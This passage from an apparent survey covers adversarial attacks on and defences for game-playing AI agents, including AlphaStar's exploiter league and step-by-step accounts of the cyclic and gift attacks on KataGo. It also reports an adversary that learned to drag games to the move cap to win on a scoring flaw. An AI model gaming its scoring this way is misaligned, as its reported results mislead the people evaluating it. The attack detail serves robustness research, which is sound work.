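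| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Yao and colleagues' diversity reward, equilibrium weights | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| Yao and colleagues' diversity reward, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| One shared network for all policies, equilibrium weights | 0.337 | 0.225 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was clearly ahead of ordinary PSRO early on but not by the end, which is consistent with the objection that the safest mixture is not necessarily the best one to train against. The diversity reward helped with equal weights but not with equilibrium weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that favouring diverse policies does not reliably improve a population. When they kept Global PSRO's candidates but picked among them at random, much of its advantage disappeared, so the selection step matters more than the variety.

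The Goofspiel figures are estimates that depend on a learned attacker. Global PSRO selects policies using a version of the same estimate that takes less compute, so the comparison might favour it. But it also had the lowest figures on Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. On Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO matched or slightly beat it.

### One protagonist against many opponents

Lanctot and colleagues never trained an attacker against their Laser Tag agents. In a 2022 workshop paper, Czempin and Gleave trained one in a zero-sum version of the game and tested a much simpler population defence. They suspected that fine-tuning had failed to protect the humanoid runner because the runner had met too few kinds of adversary.

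The method trains one agent, the protagonist, against *n* opponents. The opponents have the same network design and goal, and differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Training alternates between updating the opponents against a frozen protagonist and updating the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. With *n* = 1, this is essentially self-play. The method uses no payoff table, and the protagonist is a single network that a developer can deploy directly.

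Czempin and Gleave give two reasons why this might work. A future attacker will train much as the opponents did, so its policy is likely to resemble one of theirs. As *n* grows, it may also become easier for the protagonist to learn one sound policy than to memorise *n* separate responses. Unlike PSRO, though, the method does not store old opponents. All *n* opponents keep changing, so the protagonist can forget how to beat a strategy that they have all abandoned.

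Others had already tried populations of adversaries in related problems. Czempin and Gleave describe a 2020 study by Vinitsky and colleagues in which adversaries disturbed the physics of a control task. Adding more of them soon stopped helping, because they shared a fixed training budget and each learned less as their number grew. Czempin and Gleave instead gave every opponent as many training timesteps as the protagonist.

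Each protagonist trained for 25 million timesteps and was then frozen. New adversaries trained against it for up to 50 million timesteps, using the same attack as in the humanoid study. Each setting had five protagonists trained from different seeds and three adversaries per protagonist, for a total of 15 attacks.

In this version of Laser Tag, a tagged player loses a point, so an average score above zero means the adversary is beating its victim. On average, adversaries reached this level against self-play victims after fewer than 15 million timesteps, less than 60% of the number used to train the victims. Self-play victims varied widely, and some held out well.

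Training against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents delayed the attack. The number of timesteps an adversary needed generally rose with population size, though the results were noisy and each increase brought a smaller gain. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps as against an agent trained by self-play.

Adversaries that kept training still beat the hardened agents on average. But against undefended self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million timesteps, so the self-play agents appeared more robust than the hardened ones by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training is less stable against self-play agents. The results also varied more between self-play agents than between hardened ones.

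That late decline does little to protect self-play agents. An attacker can save its policy at regular intervals and use the best one, which here would be the version from 20 million timesteps. An attack that works only on lucky seeds is still a threat, because the attacker needs only one success. The population defence made results more predictable and delayed the attacker's success, but did not prevent it.

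In **Simple Push**, two players move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one. The aggressor scores by being closer to the target than the defender is, so it has to work out the target from the defender's movements.

The attack initially failed, perhaps because the players had so few ways to influence each other. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each player sends one of 50 symbols to the other. The symbols do not affect the score, and an optimal player would ignore them. With this channel, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's training partner had. An adversary playing the aggressor gained little, probably because the defender already knows the target and has less need to watch its opponent.

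Populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents all protected the aggressor about equally well. An adversary had to train for at least as long as the victim before it outperformed the victim's training opponents, and even after training twice as long, it outperformed them only modestly. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, so two opponents cover most of them.

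They also mention a less encouraging explanation, that a little variety may be enough to neutralise the added channel. A self-play aggressor can come to rely on how its partner sends symbols. A second partner with different habits would make the symbols unreliable, and the aggressor would learn to ignore them. If so, the result shows how to remove one artificial weakness but offers little evidence about games with many strategies.

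### What the population costs

With *n* opponents, the defence takes *n* + 1 times as many timesteps as training the protagonist alone, because every opponent trains for as long as the protagonist. In Simple Push with two opponents, that is 75 million timesteps instead of 25 million. In Laser Tag with 80 opponents, it is about 2 billion, and this 81-fold increase roughly doubled the training the attacker needed. Attacking a self-play victim had used up to 60% as much compute as training it, whereas even the longest attack on the 80-opponent protagonist used about 2.5% as much as training the protagonist and its opponents.

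Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, because the opponents can train in parallel and developers usually have more computing power than the people attacking them. A developer who offers an agent only through an online service can also limit how many games an attacker plays. This limit helps less when attackers can train against a substitute, as Guo and colleagues showed in the humanoid games, and not at all when anyone can download the agent. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that the defence is unlikely to stop an attacker with the resources of a state.

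A further argument is that a developer with spare compute has few other uses for it, because continuing self-play after it has converged usually achieves nothing. The experiment did not test this. Its self-play victims trained for 25 million timesteps, so the comparison does not show how robust self-play would be with the 2 billion that the largest population used, or whether the same compute would give more protection in a method that stores old opponents or deliberately selects new ones. Czempin and Gleave suggest PSRO and more diverse opponents as ways to get similar protection with less compute.

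## StarCraft II: a league with dedicated exploiters

Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent in their population the same goal and relied on random starting weights for variety. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against opponents with different goals, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this setup a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

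In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes, and each step offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. Many strategies beat one another in cycles.

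An agent rarely discovers a new strategy by trial and error alone in a game this large. One that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, so it learns to stop building them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Every agent in the league started from one of these networks, and training penalized it for behaving very differently from that network. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version.

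### Main agents and exploiters

The league had twelve learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Every so often, an agent added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool, where it remained as a possible opponent. The pool grew to almost 900 players.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To become the finished agent | To find weaknesses in the current main agents | To find weaknesses shared by the whole pool |
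| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games), the whole pool (50%), and past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Current main agents | The whole pool |
| When it adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats everyone in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
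| Reset to the imitation network | Never | Every time it adds a copy | 25% of the time when it adds a copy |

A newly reset main exploiter would lose almost every game against a current main agent and learn little. So while it wins less than 20% of its games, it spends half its time playing against older copies of the main agents.

An exploiter can rely on a trick that most opponents would punish, as long as the trick beats its target. Resetting the exploiter makes it start its search over, and it may find a different trick. A saved copy keeps the old trick in the main agents' training, which helps them remember how to counter it. The humanoid runner's defenders went through one round of attack and retraining, whereas the league repeats such rounds automatically and keeps the old attackers.

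Each exploiter has limited training time. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours, or 2% of a main agent's 44-day training run. The blocker that beat the humanoid runner had a similar relative budget, but a main exploiter starts with skills learned by imitating human players.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

AlphaStar chose opponents from the pool with a form of prioritised sampling called prioritised fictitious self-play. If the agent beats opponent B in a fraction x(B) of games, the probability of facing B next is

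f(x(B)) / [sum of f(x(C)) over every opponent C in the pool].

The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that beat the agent, and does so more strongly as *p* increases. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

Suppose an agent wins 90% of games against an old copy of itself, 50% against a recent copy and 20% against an exploiter. The table shows the share of its next games the agent would play against each opponent.

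| Weighting | Old copy | Recent copy | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Once the agent learns to win 60% of its games against the exploiter, the 1 − x weighting shifts its time to 40% against the exploiter and 50% against the recent copy.

This weighting matters most when a weakness is rare. If an agent always loses to one opponent in a pool of 100 and always beats the rest, the 1 − x weighting makes it play that opponent in every game, instead of in 1% of games, until it starts to win. Vinyals and colleagues describe the method as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average. This worst result only covers players already in the pool.

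### What each part of the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in shorter runs on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Win rate against worst past version |
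|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, chosen equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half past versions chosen by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat earlier versions of itself. Its rating was only 21 points below that of the mixed method, but on average it won less than half its games against the past version that beat it most often. Training only against past versions fixed the forgetting but lowered the rating by hundreds of points. Mixing the two methods avoided both problems.

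They then added exploiters to the mixed method.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected score between two leagues when each plays its best mixture of players. Vinyals and colleagues use it as a measure of exploitability. But it measures the whole league, including exploiters that nobody would deploy, and only against opponents that already exist. A single main agent could be much easier to exploit than its league.

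In the full 44-day run, main agents consistently beat older main agents. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Main exploiters became less successful over time, and main agents improved against 17 held-out opponents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as signs of growing robustness. However, exploiters would also become less successful if the main agents became too strong for them to make progress in 22 hours, even if the main agents still had weaknesses.

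### Ladder games and the loss to MaNa

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, while the imitation networks alone had been rated above 84%. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's tensor processing units for 44 days. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so exploiters used three quarters of the hardware.

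Ladder opponents had little chance to study AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues ended an earlier test after the agents' anonymity was compromised, and spread the final games over several accounts to make the agents harder to identify. They state that results under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if opponents played it repeatedly.

Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a fresh adversary against the frozen final agents, the test that the humanoid runner failed. The main exploiters came closest to this, but the main agents kept learning while the exploiters trained. Vinyals and colleagues released game replays, pseudocode and a description of the network, but their data and code statement does not list the trained agents, which an outside attacker would need to play against. Guo and colleagues attacked StarCraft II agents in 2021, but those agents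 came from a much smaller version of the game.

Some results against human players hint at weaknesses. In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. MaNa then won a follow-up game against a prototype that had to move a camera, as human players do. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) dates the public challenge to January 2019. MaNa had played five games against the system by then, but the prototype also had a new interface, so one win is not enough to tell whether his experience or the interface made the difference.

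In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that ladder replays show top-ranked human players easily beating AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets near the opponent's base early in the game. They attribute these losses to AlphaStar's failure to scout. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the strategies of their held-out opponents, so AlphaStar lost to a kind of attack that the league's internal tests had covered. The final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against other Protoss players, too few to show how reliably an opponent could win this way.

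### OpenAI Five's public arena

OpenAI opened an arena where people could play repeatedly against OpenAI Five, knowing what they were playing. Five, trained by self-play, controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2 and had just beaten the world champions. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one bot, and opened the arena partly to learn how far the same was true of Five. Irpan (2019), writing a few days before the arena opened, recalled that the one-on-one bot had defeated several professionals before visitors at a Dota 2 tournament found gimmicks that beat it. He expected someone to find one that worked against Five too, because so many people would try.

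OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42 from 18 to 21 April 2019, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Packt Hub reports that the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games OpenAI Five won. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

One team won ten games. At the average human success rate, ten wins would take about 1,700 games, far more than anyone could play in four days, so that team was much better than average, had found a weakness in the bot, or both. The 115 players who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, and most held the game's top rank, so skill may explain many of the losses. A repeatable gimmick that weaker players could also use would be clearer evidence of an exploit. Nearly a quarter of the bot's losses in the arena came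 from one team, which shows that its average result is a poor guide to how it does against its most dangerous opponent.

### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

In 2023, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league and ran it for ten days. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Huang and colleagues suspect that when the main agent is strong, an exploiter has too little chance of finding a winning strategy by free exploration. This supports the explanation that exploiters in the original league declined because they failed to find the main agent's weaknesses, rather than because few remained.

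*TStarBot-X* (2020), an earlier attempt to reproduce the league, found that a league of one main agent and four exploiters had limited strength and variety of strategies. To address this, its developers started exploiters from several imitation networks. Huang and colleagues instead assigned most exploiters a strategy to try. In their system, ROA-Star, each guided exploiter gets one of 193 build orders taken from human games and keeps it until its next reset.

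After about 30% of resets, the exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and practises a build order that agent already wins with often, to find mistakes in the details of fighting and unit control. After another 50%, it starts from the imitation network and practises a build order that the main agent executes poorly, to try to find a neglected strategy. After the remaining 20%, it explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

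Getting an exploiter to follow an unfamiliar build order required a new reward. AlphaStar rewarded overall similarity to the target build order, so agents could earn much of that reward by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star's neglected-strategy exploiters earn credit for each correct item only until their first mistake, and a second training signal pushes them towards the item they missed. On six rarely used build orders, exploiters trained with the old reward never completed the sequence correctly through its final item, while those trained with the new method did so between 50% and 80% of the time.

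ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent has built out of sight, and is rewarded for scouting that improves the prediction. This raised the rebuilt AlphaStar's win rate from 22% to 52% after five days of training when it played against one strategy built around a ground unit called the Stalker.

Huang and colleagues compared main agents from ten-day runs of both systems against every player in both leagues.

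| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won most of its games, but one opponent beat it almost every time. ROA-Star's 44% is less informative than it looks because its main agent had already trained against exploiters from its own league, while no exploiter in the other league had trained to beat it. Neither figure measures performance against a new adversary trained to beat the finished agent.

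In its strongest test, ROA-Star, after 50 days of training, played 20 games against each of three professionals ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. The professionals could watch replays between games and had a week's break halfway through. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses, and two of the three chose a payment scheme that paid more for wins. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. It also won three of five games against the player ranked second.

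Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating the agent. But its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. The agent led all three early on, so it must have lost more than half of its remaining games against the two who finished level with it. Twenty games may have been too few for the professionals to perfect an exploit.

Huang and colleagues claim to have used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. By their own count, ROA-Star's main agent trained for 44 billion steps, about a quarter of the 190 billion for one of AlphaStar's main agents. They also trained four agents for one race on one map, whereas AlphaStar trained twelve for three races.

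### Using the victim's own evaluation

An exploiter that receives a reward only at the end of a game has to work out which of its many actions mattered. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it a hint after every action, taken from the main agent's own estimate of how the game is going. In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. Their reward is

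game reward − αγ × max Q(next state, action),

where Q is the main agent's estimate of its future reward, the maximum is over its possible actions, γ is the discount on later rewards and α sets the strength of the hint. The hint disappears when the game ends.

In Bairamian and colleagues' main experiment, a win is worth 10, a loss −10, and α is 0.01. The exploiter loses about 0.06 if its move leaves the main agent with an estimate of +6, and gains about 0.06 if the estimate drops to −6. They also shift these hints downwards so that they are never positive, because an exploiter could otherwise prolong a game to collect them.

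The main agent's estimate may be wrong, especially when an exploiter plays in an unfamiliar way. If the main agent estimates that it is winning while walking into a trap, the hint discourages the exploiter from setting that trap. Keeping α small limits the effect of such errors. In Connect Four, an agent playing against an opponent that looked only three moves ahead learned to lose most of its games when it relied entirely on the opponent's evaluation. An agent that combined a weak hint with the real result learned faster than one without the hint.

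Bairamian and colleagues then trained small leagues for duels in *For Honor*, a sword-fighting game made by Ubisoft. Each league had one main agent and one main exploiter, and used no human data, one machine to run the game and two graphics processors for learning. An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. Over about 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters and the ordinary method produced 13. In 24-hour runs, the new method produced 11 with each of three random seeds. Runs that rewarded exploiters for hitting the opponent, or penalised them for being hit, produced at most nine.

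The main agent trained with the new method won 80% of 1,000 duels against the agent from the ordinary league, 70% against the one trained with defensive exploiters and 66% against the one trained with aggressive exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but these duels between finished agents from each method's best seed measure strength more than exploitability. The number of exploiters also does not reliably predict the result. The defensive method finished more exploiters than the ordinary one, yet its main agent lost 67% of its duels against the ordinary league's agent.

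### Population training for cyber defence in 2025

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a simplified computer security game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server, and neither automatically learns when the other has taken it. Each can give up points to seize the resource, or fewer points to check who controls it. The defender used PSRO, so it trained against mixtures of attackers, but it had no dedicated exploiters like AlphaStar's.

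The defender earned an average reward of 31 against the rule-based attackers used in training, compared with 23 for a defender trained by repeated best responses. Against a rule-based attacker it had never faced, it earned 32, while the other defender earned 14. That attacker had not learned from playing the defender, so the experiment tested how well the defence worked against an unfamiliar opponent, but did not measure how exploitable it was.

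## Go: patching a superhuman program against known attacks

Anyone can download KataGo, so outside researchers can train adversaries against an exact copy, which they could not do with AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues released the first such attacks in 2022. KataGo's developer, David Wu, then changed its training to counter them, and the researchers attacked the new versions. The exchange ran until 2024 and tested how much protection a program gains from training on known attacks.

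### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

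A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, although its stones stay on the board until the opponent captures them.

The experiments used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in an area that touches only their stones. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position, which stops players from capturing and recapturing forever.

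### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead. Each visit follows a path through the positions already examined, adds one new position and evaluates it with the network. When it is KataGo's turn on that path, the search follows the move with the highest

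average value + α × *p* × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*),

where *p* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of those visits that tried this move, and α is a constant. With α = 1 and *N* = 401, a move with *p* = 0.5 that the search has tried 300 times gets a bonus of 0.03. An untried move with *p* = 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.2. The search therefore gets around to moves that the network considers unlikely, but it still relies on the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. After the last visit, KataGo favours the move it has tried most often.

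Wang and colleagues estimate that the June 2022 network had an Elo rating of about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and 4,500 at 512 visits. The top human player was then rated 3,845. These estimates come from chains of matches between programs, so they depend on playing strength being transitive.

### Victim-play

KataGo normally learns from the moves of both sides in games against itself. Wang and colleagues' adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, a procedure they call victim-play.

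Like the attacker in ISMCTS-BR, the adversary searches ahead by sampling its opponent's moves from the opponent's own network. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search inside the adversary's, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The main attacks sampled from the network alone, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

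The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for KataGo's, and starts from random weights. Because it would lose every game to the finished KataGo at first, it trains against early KataGo checkpoints, which are public, and moves on to a stronger opponent once its win rate passes a threshold. Starting from trained weights does not necessarily help. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

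### The passing attack

Wang and colleagues first attacked KataGo when it was playing without search. Their adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through areas that KataGo controlled. A human player might well consider those stones dead and KataGo the winner. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for the empty parts of those areas, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

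This adversary won 99.9% of its games after 20 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. (A GPU-day here is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 processor.) In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a lead of 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 points on the next move.

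Some observers suggested that KataGo was only following human custom, in which players agree on which stones are dead before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that they turned off KataGo's options for human-style play and that it lost under rules it had trained on. But Wu estimated that close variants of these rules made up only a few percent to 20% of its training data, so limited training under such rules may partly explain the losses.

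A small amount of search largely stopped the attack. The adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

Wang and colleagues then hard-coded a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. An existing algorithm identifies this territory exactly, as the area around groups that the opponent could not capture even if KataGo passed every turn. With this rule, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another.

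The rule made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. The patched version won 46% of games against the unpatched one, both without search and at 2,048 visits. The rule also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A program that cannot pass may have to move there. In one position, unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the standoff and would lose by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions consistently, although it lost to unpatched KataGo.

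### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the patched program, raising KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits. The new adversary exploits a different weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of its own stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the ring's liberties and captures it.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. The winning margin tends to be large whichever side wins. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the researchers' website, shows eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

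| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the rule | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, without the rule | 82% |
| 10 million visits, without the rule | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

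Search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture, because the network misjudges the positions leading up to it. The adversary adapted by delaying the capture. Against KataGo at 1,600 visits, an earlier version left an average of 6.4 moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The final version, playing against 10 million visits, left an average of 8.4. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move. It still chose a losing move every time.

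The cyclic adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate 10%, because they calculate that KataGo's training used more computation. A checkpoint from about a third of the way through the adversary's training won 65% of games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The amateurs who beat the adversary included one of the researchers, a novice who won as both black and white. The adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it still modelled its opponents as KataGo, which may have made it weaker against humans.

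### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Both are strong Go programs that learned by self-play. These win rates are low, but the adversary had never played either program before and was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and expert Go player, did much better. He studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot, which someone outside the team ran. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

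These results show that an attacker can learn the strategy from a program that is open to study and adapt it to one that is not, such as FineArt. The attack therefore does not depend on a freak sequence of moves that confuses one network.

### Starting training games from known attacks

The rule against early passing worked because an algorithm can decide exactly when passing is safe. Wu had no comparable rule for rings, so since December 2022 he has used training instead. A small share of KataGo's self-play games now begin from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. If the ring dies, the network learns that the ring's owner was losing. If the search finds a move that saves the ring, the network learns to suggest it.

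The share was initially 0.08%, or one game in 1,250, and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found and contributed new cyclic positions. Such a small share hardly affects ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues note that starting from chosen positions also takes fewer games than playing against the adversary itself, but somebody has to find and add the positions.

The original adversary gradually stopped winning. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. With 32 visits of search, the network won all 50 games.

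Some evidence suggests that training changed the part of the network involved in the weakness. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The undefended network's activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

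The improvement did not hold when Wang and colleagues trained the old adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

This attack won less often than the original and needed more training for each gain. Wang and colleagues concluded that much more training on adversarial positions might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

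### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had by then trained on cyclic positions for a year. One adversary, which started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned to capture rings, won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a superhuman level. It used the following method:

1. The adversary leaves a group inside KataGo's territory. The group is dead because it has only one eye.
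2. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, forming a pair that the adversary can capture. This is the gift, and KataGo gains nothing from it.
3. The adversary captures the pair with a single stone.
4. KataGo would normally recapture that stone. But doing so would restore the board to how it looked just before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
5. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye. Its dead group is now alive, and KataGo loses the points it was counting on there.

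KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere, because once both players had added stones, the recapture would no longer repeat an old position. The adversary therefore needs a board with few such threats. *Positional adversarial training*, also on the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo offered harmless gifts from move 206 on. A gift at move 344 revived one large group, and another at move 366 decided the game.

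KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves those rules forbid. An ordinary player would avoid the problem by connecting the stones instead of offering them.

Patching KataGo by training it on positions with rings did not protect it against gift attacks. This weakness probably existed before the patch. When Tseng and colleagues reported it, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. Wang and colleagues' adversary may have missed it because rings worked so well.

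The gift attack is more limited than the cyclic one and much less effective when KataGo searches more. Pelrine reproduced it at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the groups, but KataGo did not offer the gift.

Training this adversary also exposed a flaw in the experiment. Tseng and colleagues had capped games at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood at that point. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit, where it could be ahead in a game it would eventually have lost. Counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary cut their share from 59% to 22%, and a harsher penalty cut it to zero.

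### More cyclic attacks

The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues gave the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network another 1,098 GPU-days of training. It then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same pattern inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that training the network on cyclic positions had left fewer variations that worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with this version of the attack, at 512 visits. He won by threatening to cut off part of the ring, a natural and valuable move that also filled one of the ring's liberties.

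In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. This took effect faster than the first patch had. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits from 91% to no wins in 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from the May 2023 attack further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and longer than before. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training, because games against KataGo at high visits had come to require a lot of compute.

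| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Added training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | First cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,697 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner pattern | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 |
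| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 |

The last column does not show that KataGo became easier to beat, because it leaves out the compute used to train the earlier adversary from which each attack started, and because the networks differ in design. But the figures do not support the hope that each round of patching would make the next attack require more compute. KataGo does seem harder to beat at high visit counts than in 2022, though, when the adversary won most of its games even at 10 million visits.

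The large-ring adversary also beat the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. The February patch therefore did not create this weakness, and the previous attack had missed it. Pelrine found the new version easier to learn and used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

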